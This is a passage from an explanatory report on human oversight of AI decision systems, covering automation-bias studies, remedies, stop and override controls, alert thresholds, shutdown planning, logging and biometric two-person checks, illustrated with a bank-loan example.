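Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct outputs. The standard reference on the combined effect is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Combinations lost accuracy mainly in decision tasks and did better in creative tasks. They tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

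Few of those experiments used modern language models, but later results with such models mostly fit the pattern. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each, most of them with advice from GPT-4. The model alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those that had its advice.

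In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, too, most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They followed it so loosely that they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a counterexample. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made different mistakes that cancelled out. That benefit depends on people making their own diagnoses, so the study provides little evidence about reviewers who start from the AI's answer.

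How much unwarranted overriding a process can tolerate depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *p* is the share of wrong outputs, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false override rate, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

For the bank, *p* is 5%, so *f* must be less than one nineteenth of *h*. Suppose 15 of the day's 300 refusals are wrong and the reviewers catch 12 of them, a high hit rate of 80%. If they also overturn 5% of the 285 correct refusals, they make about 14 new mistakes, and the bank ends up with about two more wrong decisions than it would have with no review.

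The formula treats all mistakes as equal, which they rarely are. If the bank thinks refusing a good customer is worse than lending to a doubtful one, it can accept more false overrides. The same applies to the meta-analysis. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who only have to detect errors from a partnership that outperforms both the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for the second, which is a more demanding standard. Oversight that slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worthwhile if it prevents the few mistakes that ruin someone.

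### How much the remedies help

Several remedies change what reviewers see or when they see it. One is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises experiments on people, reports that this reduces over-reliance. But it may also make the AI less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

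Hiding the AI's suggestion suits the bank's refusals better than it suits emergency medicine. The bank wants an independent check, and its 12-minute review already allows time to decide from the file. In a hospital where the AI is usually better than the doctor on duty, hiding its suggestion could lead to deaths.

Some experimental evidence supports showing reviewers how uncertain an AI's output is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. All physicians could consult the recommendations, but half also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. The physicians who saw this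 extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

If the result holds up, a small change to a screen produced a large gain. But the traffic light also gave physicians a second opinion, because its colour came from the average rating of three language models from different families. A provider that based the colour on its own model's confidence would not be giving a second opinion, and the screen would show no warning when the model was confidently wrong. The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rating and how much from the general accuracy figure.

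Explanations are the remedy designers use most often, and the one with the most mixed evidence. Spitzer and colleagues compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice to radiologists. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The table shows how often the radiologists adopted the model's diagnosis, or the first one on its list. Some results are ranges because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

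| What the radiologists saw | Adopted when the diagnosis was right | Adopted when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list with reasons | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Physicians relied on wrong outputs much more when the model gave them a list of five options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking about a sixth option. The cases may also explain part of the difference, since the model made different mistakes in different formats and those in the list may have been more believable.

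Radiologists who saw an AI model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to physicians being able to check the reasoning and reject flawed advice. Their figures only partly support this explanation, because the radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Among cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant.

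Other evidence supports this. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see on the screen that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman, but this did not make them less likely to follow the generic AI. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

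How much an explanation helps seems to depend on whether it makes checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the output takes little effort compared with doing the task alone. For example, a loan reviewer can only believe or disbelieve the explanation "income unstable", but if the software links to the three bank statements it used, she can check them herself and may notice that a fourth is missing.

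Holding reviewers accountable may work better than paying them for accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The sum was small, and no bonus can make people spot an error they don't understand. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found fewer automation errors among people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Reviewers who are accountable only for their speed, however, have a reason to agree with the software.

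In both trials with planted errors, the physicians had taken courses on AI, but wrong advice still misled many of them. Neither trial had an untrained group for comparison, so the courses may still have helped. Experience of actual errors might teach more than a lecture about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes research in which people's first encounters with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. But when Beck and colleagues showed half their participants three wrong figures at the start, those participants were no better at catching later errors. They received no feedback, so they may not have realised the figures were wrong. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, according to HCAMag.

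No remedy in these experiments brought reviewers close to catching every error. The bank could reasonably combine an independent first judgement, links to the evidence and a warning from a separate model, but nobody has shown that the gains from each add together.

### Green's critique and Laux's answer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed or controversial tools look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

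The experiments support a weaker form of the first objection. Reviewers often miss errors, and professional training does not reliably prevent this. But catching four out of five simple slips is useful, and most radiologists rejected the model's wrong diagnoses when they saw them without a list. It is fair to say that reviewers cannot catch some errors, such as a ranking that disadvantages women when they see only individual files, but whether they can catch others depends on the design.

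These experiments cannot confirm the second objection, since none of them studied how institutions decide to buy software or how the public reacts, but the Joint Research Centre's result gives it some support. If professionals who know that a tool discriminates still pass on its discrimination, their presence is no reason to consider the tool safe.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted the tool. Walter (2023) likewise recommends relying on human monitors only where they have been proven effective for the specific case.

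This part of Green's argument has the best support. The share of errors reviewers catch varies so much with the task, the kind of error and the screen layout that a provider can't predict it from the literature and has to measure it. Testing adds cost, and a test before launch may overstate what reviewers will catch months later, when they have seen few errors and have a queue to clear. Green's proposal also concerns public agencies. A private bank has no comparable public to ask, although a regulator or certifier could demand the same evidence.

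In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and argues that oversight should be arranged so that somebody else finds the errors a reviewer misses. Democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, and Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this tradition: overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, be accountable and work transparently.

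The evidence supports Laux's starting point more firmly than his remedies. Gaudeul and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They want organisations to monitor the combined results of people and AI, let reviewers record why they overrode a recommendation, and give reviewers data on their own performance and biases. Monitoring combined results would at least reveal discrimination that nobody can see in a single file. But their experiment tested none of these measures, and none of the studies above tested limited terms of office.

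If two loan reviewers both see the software's recommendation, they may agree because of it, so Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality. A second reviewer adds much more if she decides without seeing the recommendation or her colleague's verdict. Before launch, the bank can test whether she adds enough by trying both arrangements on the same files with planted errors. If neither catches enough errors, the bank can draw on Laux's principles for ideas about a third arrangement, and Green's principles are a reason not to launch until one works.

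## Building the means to reject, reverse and stop

A reviewer who notices a wrong output can correct it only if the provider has built a control to do so. The draft European standard published by DIN lists four such controls: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. Until the standard is final, a provider can work with the definitions below.

| Control | What the person does | What the system must then do | What can defeat it | Record it should leave |
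|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Sets the output aside and decides without it | Let the case continue and keep the output out of later steps | A form that already contains the output, or another program that reads it | That the person saw the output and did not use it |
| Override | Replaces the output with her own decision | Carry out her decision and leave it in place | A later recalculation that restores the old output | Both decisions, and who made the second |
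| Reverse | Cancels a decision that has taken effect | Undo the steps that followed and list those it cannot undo | Effects outside the system, or no record of the earlier state | The original decision, the reversal and any harm that remains |
| Transition to a safe state | Stops the system or part of it | Come to a harmless halt and stay there until someone restarts it | A lost connection, or work that nobody can do without the system | Who gave the order, when the system reached the safe state and who restarted it |

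Disregarding an output often fails unnoticed, although it looks like the easiest of the four. Suppose a loan reviewer ignores the software's recommendation and approves a freelancer after reading her bank statements. If the software also sets the interest rate from the same risk score, the output the reviewer disregarded still affects what she pays. The provider therefore has to trace every place an output goes, not only the reviewer's screen.

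An override can fail hours after it seemed to work. Some software rescores all open cases overnight, which can turn a reviewer's approval back into a refusal. An assessor can test for this by overriding a few outputs and checking after the next scheduled run whether the overrides are still in place.

### Why an insulin dose can be overridden but not reversed

Whether a decision can be reversed depends on what has already happened outside the system. In the insulin pump example from AESIA, a doctor checks each proposed dose before the patient fills the pump. If the software proposes eight units and the doctor changes it to five, the override works completely. If the patient has already received eight units, the doctor can correct the record but can't remove the insulin. She can tell the patient to eat sugar and keep measuring their blood sugar, which compensates for the dose without reversing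 it.

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls such changes to the outside world side effects and warns that some are permanent. A button labelled "undo" on the pump's screen would be dangerous because a hurried doctor might approve a dose believing she could withdraw it later. For each kind of output, the provider should state the last moment an override can prevent the effect, and what people can restore or compensate for after that.

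### What counts as a safe state

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so a system with a frozen screen is in an unsafe state if nobody knows what its software is doing.

Switching off is enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but a moving driverless vehicle may have to slow down gradually and warn other road users, according to the German audit catalogue from which the bank took its levels of autonomy. If an application has a high protection requirement for safety, the catalogue requires a stop function that takes priority over all other functions, eliminates every danger from the parts the application controls, and stays active until someone explicitly confirms a reset. Anyone who wants to reserve the stop function for certain people must justify this in detail. Stopping should be easier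 than restarting, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an unnecessary restart.

The definition does not specify whose unwanted consequences count. In an ISO/IEC example, an AI system wrongly predicts that a customer won't repay and blocks her loan. Under the specification, this is a failure, but it does not mean that the system has entered an unsafe state. A bank that copied the definition without naming applicants among the people it protects could certify a stop procedure that leaves all of them without help.

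Stopping a system can also leave work half-finished. If someone stops the loan software after it has sent an approval letter but before it has paid out the money, the customer may sign a contract for a car she cannot pay for. The bank could prevent this by making the letter and the payment a single "atomic operation", the ISO/IEC term for an operation that a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. A stop would then leave the customer with both or neither.

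### Reviewing later, answering alerts and watching live

Someone also has to notice when a control is needed. The draft standard has three categories of measure for this, each suited to a different kind of danger.

Retrospective review examines decisions after they have taken effect, when the only remedies in an individual case are reversal or compensation. It suits harm that is easy to undo and errors that become visible only across many cases, such as a higher refusal rate for women.

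In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in when the software or a separate monitor signals a problem. It works if dangerous cases are rare, produce a sign that a machine can measure, and leave the person enough time to react. Its weakness is that nobody gets an alert for a danger the designers didn't foresee.

Continuous monitoring is suitable when harm can develop within minutes and its signs are too varied to specify in advance. A remote operator watching a delivery robot cross a crowded square may see that a child is about to climb on it, even though no one wrote a rule for that. Continuous monitoring is the most expensive category, and long uneventful periods make it hard for operators to stay attentive.

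The bank from the earlier sections has its reviewers decide all 300 daily refusals and reread 60 approvals, which leaves 840 approvals a day unread. Live monitoring would add little, since a person watching approvals scroll past could not judge any of them. The 60 rereadings are retrospective review, and the bank could add alerts for the 840 unread approvals. The bank may have to set up part of the alert system, because the draft has a heading on notifications that deployers implement. For example, the provider's software might generate the alerts while the bank decides who receives them.

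### Where to set the alert threshold

An alert threshold trades missed errors against false alarms. Suppose 42 of the 840 unread approvals each day (5%) are wrong, and the provider offers two settings. As before, each review takes 12 minutes and a reviewer can handle 30 files a day.

| Setting | Wrong approvals flagged | Correct approvals flagged | Alerts a day | Extra reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
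| Sensitive | 34 of 42 | 80 of 798 | 114 | 4 |
| Selective | 21 of 42 | 16 of 798 | 37 | 2 |

The sensitive setting flags 13 more wrong approvals but raises 77 more alerts, or about 70 minutes of review for each additional error. This is more efficient than reading files at random, which would take four hours per error. But both figures are correct only if reviewers recognise every error they see, which is unlikely given the experiments in the previous section.

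False alarms also change how people respond to alerts. At the sensitive setting, 70% of the alerts concern correct approvals, so a reviewer may start to assume that alerts are false. If only one alert in a hundred were genuine, she would probably dismiss many of the real ones, much as in the experiments on visual search. Adding alerts can therefore cause people to catch fewer errors.

The audit catalogue leaves the threshold to the provider, who has to specify, for each kind of fault the software must intercept, how often detection may fail and how quickly the software must respond. If performance worsens gradually, the provider also has to justify the point at which detection begins. Each fault then needs an assigned response, such as handing control to the user or moving to a safe state.

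The bank should also decide who may change the threshold. On a busy day, a manager could raise it until the available staff could handle the number of alerts, and the remaining alerts would still get a careful answer. The log should therefore show every change to the threshold and who made it.

### Planning a shutdown

The audit catalogue calls for written shutdown scenarios, which include accidents but also problems such as discrimination that nobody can resolve immediately. For each scenario, the provider sets out what has happened, why it justifies a shutdown, how urgent the shutdown is, who carries it out and how, what replaces the lost function, and what effects to expect. The provider also compares the damage from stopping with the damage from continuing, and prepares for short, medium-term and permanent shutdowns and for switching off single functions.

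For the bank, three scenarios might look like this:

| What has happened | Priority | Who stops what | What replaces it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans are going to the wrong accounts | Immediate | Any reviewer stops all payouts | Staff release urgent payments by hand | Some customers get their money late |
| Refusals of freelancers have doubled, and nobody can explain why | Same day | The supervisor switches off recommendations for freelancers | Reviewers decide these files without a recommendation | Freelancers wait longer |
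| The provider is ending support | Planned over months | Management retires the software | A successor product or more reviewers | Higher costs and a period of retraining |

Partial shutdown, as in the second row, is possible only if the provider built each function so that it can stop without the others. The catalogue also requires checking which other components or business processes rely on the function. If the bank's fraud detection uses the same income estimate as the loan recommendation, switching off the estimate could let forged payslips through.

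The catalogue calls for precautions against becoming so dependent on an AI application that a complete shutdown is no longer possible in practice. The bank could easily become this dependent. Without the software, its 12 reviewers could decide only 360 of the 1,200 applications that arrive each day, so 4,200 files would be waiting after five days. Clearing them would take the whole team almost 12 working days, even if no more arrived. The prospect of such a backlog would give a manager a reason to leave faulty software running.

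AESIA expects a business continuity plan as well as a way to deactivate the system immediately. The bank's plan could limit new applications during an outage, put urgent cases first and keep trained staff in reserve in other departments. The bank should rehearse the plan, perhaps by working without the system's recommendations for one morning each quarter. If the rehearsal fails, the bank cannot honestly claim that its stop button gives it control of the system.

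### Handing control over and back

ISO/IEC requires a controllable AI system to be able to show its state to its controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The controller may be a person or another external agent, including a machine, so a system can meet both requirements without any human oversight. ISO/IEC describes controllability only as a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

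In the specification, a control point is a part of the interface where someone can apply control, and the span of control is the set of control points available for a given purpose. If the bank's supervisor can hold back letters but not payouts, her span of control is too small to stop a wrong approval. In a transfer of control, one side takes over the control points ("engagement") and the other releases them ("disengagement").

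Suppose the supervisor takes over all freelancers' applications. The software first shows her which files are undecided, which have a decision and which it is still processing. It gives up control of the files only after she has taken over and confirmed that she has control. If it gave up control earlier, some files would have no one in charge of them, and if it never did, a customer could receive an approval from the supervisor and a refusal from the software.

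Handing control back to the software is risky because the situation has changed since the supervisor took over. The software has to take in the decisions the supervisor made, or it may decide the same files again. Someone also has to confirm that the original fault is gone. The bank could return a few files and compare the results with its reviewers' decisions before it returns the rest.

Transfers can also fail. ISO/IEC notes that a system that doesn't reach the intended state can go back to its original one, and then either retry or stay there. This suits a failed software update, but after a failed stop command it leaves the system running when the supervisor wanted it to stop. The system should alert her at once that it is still running, and she needs a second way to stop it that doesn't depend on the first.

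That second way should be outside the model. According to ISO/IEC, designers can never list in advance all the states of a system based on deep learning, and a system can enter an "out of control state" in which it cannot receive or execute instructions, for example because the connection has failed. The bank can still block payouts in its payment system if the loan software stops responding. An AI agent with access to many tools needs a similar external block for each tool, even if it also asks for permission.

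### What the log has to contain

Without a record, nobody can tell later whether a person intervened or whether the intervention worked. AESIA wants the system to record, in each case, both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. A log of only the final decisions would not show which ones were overrides.

The companion draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, which CEN sent to DIN and the other national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, mainly covers the system. It describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this need and still show little about what the overseer saw or did. The bank should therefore also log the software version, the information on the reviewer's screen, any alert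 and her response to it, and the time her decision took effect.

The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which is particularly useful for stop functions. If the supervisor presses stop and the payouts continue, the log should show both the command and the fact that the payouts did not stop. Otherwise an investigator might see the command and conclude that the system had stopped.

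The draft would also require providers to design for longer storage if harm is irreversible, so that logs are kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers may be too short for this. A freelancer who learns after a year that the bank refused her because of a software fault would find no evidence left. But longer storage also reduces reviewers' privacy, because the same log records in detail how each of them works.

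### Two people for every biometric match

Article 14's strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm each match.

Suppose a stadium is legally allowed to compare its 50,000 visitors with a list of banned fans, and five of those fans turn up. The system finds four of them. It also wrongly flags one visitor in a thousand, which adds 50 innocent people, so only 4 of its 54 matches are right. If a single reviewer confirms one false match in ten, guards will stop five innocent visitors. If a second reviewer with the same error rate must also confirm each match and judges independently, the expected number falls to one every two events. If she sees her colleague's verdict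 and always agrees, the number stays at five per event.

Two reviewers who must agree also miss more of the banned fans than one would. If each independently confirms 90% of the true matches, both confirm 81%. But real reviewers are never fully independent, because the same blurred picture can mislead both.

The rule does little to ensure that the two checks are independent. Under Recital 73 of the AI Act, the two people may belong to the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. To avoid unnecessary burden or delay, it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Two close colleagues could therefore comply, and the log would not show whether they had discussed the picture or whether one of them had used both accounts.

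The draft standard on human oversight has headings on mechanisms for reviewer independence, reviewers' competence and the technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs. A provider could prevent unreviewed outputs by showing a match only to the reviewers and releasing it to the guards once both have confirmed it. To keep their judgements separate, the system can hide each verdict until both reviewers have recorded theirs, and choose the second reviewer itself. It also has to treat a disagreement as a rejection. Otherwise the stadium could keep asking new reviewers until two said yes, and a weak match would eventually pass.

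The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out a minimum log for these systems, covering the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The minimum doesn't expressly include each person's verdict or how long they took to reach it. The stadium should record both, since the times can reveal careless checking.

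The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception applies only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a police force cannot exempt itself because it is short of staff. There are practical arguments for the exception; for example, a border post may have only one officer on duty at night. But it can remove the second check in cases where someone may lose her liberty or her chance of asylum because of a false match.

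The exception lifts only the requirement for two separate verifications. An officer working alone must still be able to disregard a match and stop the system. An assessor should ask the deployer which legal provision it relies on for the exception. A provider that sells to both stadiums and police forces could turn on the two-person check by default and require an administrator to enter that provision before switching the check off.

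## Preparing overseers and informing affected people

A reviewer who can override the system may not know when to do so, or may have good reason not to. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and name four conditions a person must meet to do it: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

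On their account, power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for dealing with a risk. An employer that gives a reviewer no chance to read the files therefore can't fairly blame her for errors in them, even if she signed every file. Fitting intentions are a separate condition because someone can be fully responsible for a job and still not want to do it properly.

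### What an employer can provide

Employers can meet many of the conditions through ordinary terms of employment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists suitable measures in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, but private employers can use most of the items too.

An overseer needs more than a button to have power over the system. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to let her make a difference, such as a broken stop button or objections that her workplace routinely ignores. The employer can include the right to override in the job description and guarantee that nobody suffers for halting the system over a suspected fault, as the EDPS recommends. Reviewers lack power if managers regularly restore the refusals that the reviewers have overturned.

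The checklist calls for a formal way to settle disagreements between a person and a system that reports high confidence, if necessary by going to senior management. Applying this to every override would break the bank's rule that reviewers need no colleague's permission to disagree, so the bank should use the procedure only when a reviewer asks for help.

Access to the facts means knowing what the system is doing, which interventions are possible and what each would do. The overseer's knowledge can be incomplete as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 requires people to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. A loan reviewer may understand a risk score and still not know that the software never received the applicant's second bank statement.

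The employer can require experience in assessing loans and train new reviewers on cases the software is known to get wrong. Training must continue, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. AESIA wants particular attention to training whenever the provider releases a new version of the model or its data. If reviewers learn about an update only from the odd results it produces, their employer has neglected their training.

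Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Telling her to concentrate would not help, because the job itself causes the inattention. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight, rotation between tasks, and breaks after demanding decisions. The bank already limits reviewers to 30 files a day, but a reviewer who also answers customers' calls may not have enough attention even for those.

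Bad intentions can be extreme, as with a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicting duties are a more ordinary problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. She can't do both if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

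Incentives can create the same conflict. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand because she fears she cannot justify changing it. The law firm DLA Piper warns in its commentary on the checklist, *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), that when disagreement needs more justification than agreement, a tool meant to support decisions can quietly start making them.

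The bank could ask reviewers for a one-line reason for every decision, and assess them on both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they change. The EDPS also wants organisations to measure how often people override the system. This rate is useful for understanding a team but is a poor target for an individual, because a low target would penalise reviewers for justified overrides and a high one would encourage needless ones.

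The AI Act says little about overseers' intentions. A reviewer could have everything Article 26 requires and still earn a bonus for clearing files quickly, so an assessor should ask to see the bonus scheme. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Reviewers at the bank might care more about their decisions if they learned which loans customers later repaid.

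### What overseers and affected people must know

The German audit catalogue covers information and empowerment as a separate risk area. The provider first analyses how people might operate or supervise the application wrongly, in normal use and in emergencies. The provider also considers whether people could trust the application too much or become attached to it, which topics it could manipulate them on, and what harm could follow if they don't know the business model behind it.

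The provider then sets the qualifications users need and decides how far to go to make sure they take in each piece of information. It may put the information in a manual, make users confirm that they have read it, train them, or test their knowledge. People often confirm terms without reading them, so the training and the test should cover anything a reviewer needs to know to catch an error. AESIA also recommends checking what people have learned. A good test question would describe a freelancer with uneven earnings and ask the reviewer what to check, rather than ask for a definition of automation bias. Training can also include deliberately wrong outputs.

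The manual must describe the application, its correct use and supervision, and the ways to intervene. The catalogue requires the provider to keep track of versions and review the manual at least once a year. A yearly review is too slow for software that changes every month, so the provider should also update the manual whenever a release changes what reviewers see or have to do.

Overseers and affected people need different information. For the bank, the catalogue's requirements and AESIA's advice on explanations might lead to the following lists.

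| Subject | What overseers must be told | What affected people must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Which tasks the software does and which remain theirs | That the bank uses AI, what for, and who makes the final decision |
| Reliability | Error rates, known failures and groups at particular risk | How reliable and fair the results are, in plain language |
| Individual results | How to interpret an output and check it against independent sources | Why the bank decided as it did, and what would have changed the result |
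| Intervention | How to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system | How to reach a person, choose an alternative or complain |
| Risks | The danger of trusting the software too much | How the software could influence their choices or create attachment |
| Shutdown | What justifies one, who orders it and which tasks reviewers take over | How a complaint can lead to one |

The provider has to justify anything it leaves out. Trade secrets can be a reason, and the catalogue allows providers to omit the notice that AI is in use if this is justified and proportionate. The bank can't rely on this exception, because Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

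### When a warning is not enough

A human-like appearance can lead people to believe an application has abilities it lacks, such as empathy. According to the catalogue, chatbot users may reveal personal data or spend much of their free time on a fictional relationship. Other products are designed to affect people emotionally. Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, keeps dementia patients company and is meant to reduce their stress, so its provider must weigh that benefit against the risk of dependence.

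The catalogue relies mainly on informing and educating people about these risks. This is a weak safeguard for a patient who can't understand the warning or forgets it within the hour. The provider would have to inform whoever acts for the patient and make the product safer, for example by preventing it from asking for personal data. As with automation bias, an assessor should accept a warning as a safeguard only if evidence shows that it changes what people do.

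### What affected people can do for themselves

Even if the bank's reviewers meet all four conditions, a customer they refuse has no control over the decision. The reviewer works for the bank and judges from a file, which may not show that a gap in the customer's income was parental leave. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 12 of the day's 15 wrong refusals and confirmed the other three. At that rate, about 60 customers a month would be wrongly refused even after a person had reviewed their cases.

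The customer can have a say only if she knows that the bank uses AI. The bank should tell her before she applies, because if she first learns of it in the refusal letter, it is too late for her to choose another route.

If there is an alternative, the bank should tell the customer about it. For example, the bank could let customers ask for a reviewer to decide without seeing the system's recommendation. If 5% of the 1,200 daily applicants chose this, reviewers would have 60 such files. About 15 of those would have reached them anyway as refusals, and the other 45 would require one and a half extra posts. The alternative must not cost the customer more or take weeks longer, or few people would be able to choose it.

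The affected person also needs a human contact who can open her file and either change the decision or pass it to someone who can. A call-centre employee who can only read the refusal letter aloud does not give her a real option either.

To complain effectively, the customer needs to know the reasons for the decision. In AESIA's example of family aid, the system must be able to give applicants a natural-language explanation of why it denied their application and under what conditions they would qualify. If the bank tells a customer that her income was too low in March, she can show that her employer paid her late. Detailed reasons may also help dishonest applicants, but that risk hardly justifies withholding all reasons from honest applicants.

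The catalogue requires the provider to document who evaluates complaints, how they do it and what can result, including how far a complaint can force further development or a shutdown. The EDPS adds that appeals should be accessible and easy to use, and that people's feedback should be used in retraining or updates. The bank must also correct the complainant's own case.

A workable rule might require a second reviewer to decide each complaint within ten working days, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first verdict. If the bank upheld three complaints with the same cause in a month, the supervisor would have two days to decide whether to switch off recommendations for such cases. The bank would then tell the complainants what the supervisor had decided.

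When the GDPR permits a solely automated decision because of a contract or the customer's consent, the customer has the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights, and DLA Piper notes that the assessment must describe the deployer's complaint mechanisms.

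### Whether reliance on AI erodes skill

An overseer who was competent when the bank hired her may not be three years later. The audit catalogue mentions the loss of professional skills but sets it aside as a higher-level issue, although it does cover whether users could take over the application's tasks in the long term. A certificate based on the catalogue may therefore provide little evidence of whether reviewers are keeping their skills.

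The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI software on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

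On days with AI, the figure was 25.3%. The software seemed to help compared with unaided work in the same months, but the doctors using it did no better than they had alone before it was introduced. If this pattern is real, trials that compare AI with unaided doctors who also use AI on other days may overstate its benefit.

But the two groups of patients may have differed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Zhou (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, that other differences probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly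 affect how much they find. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

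| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the removal of AI differed significantly from those before it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a modest loss, but probably not one as large as in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss.

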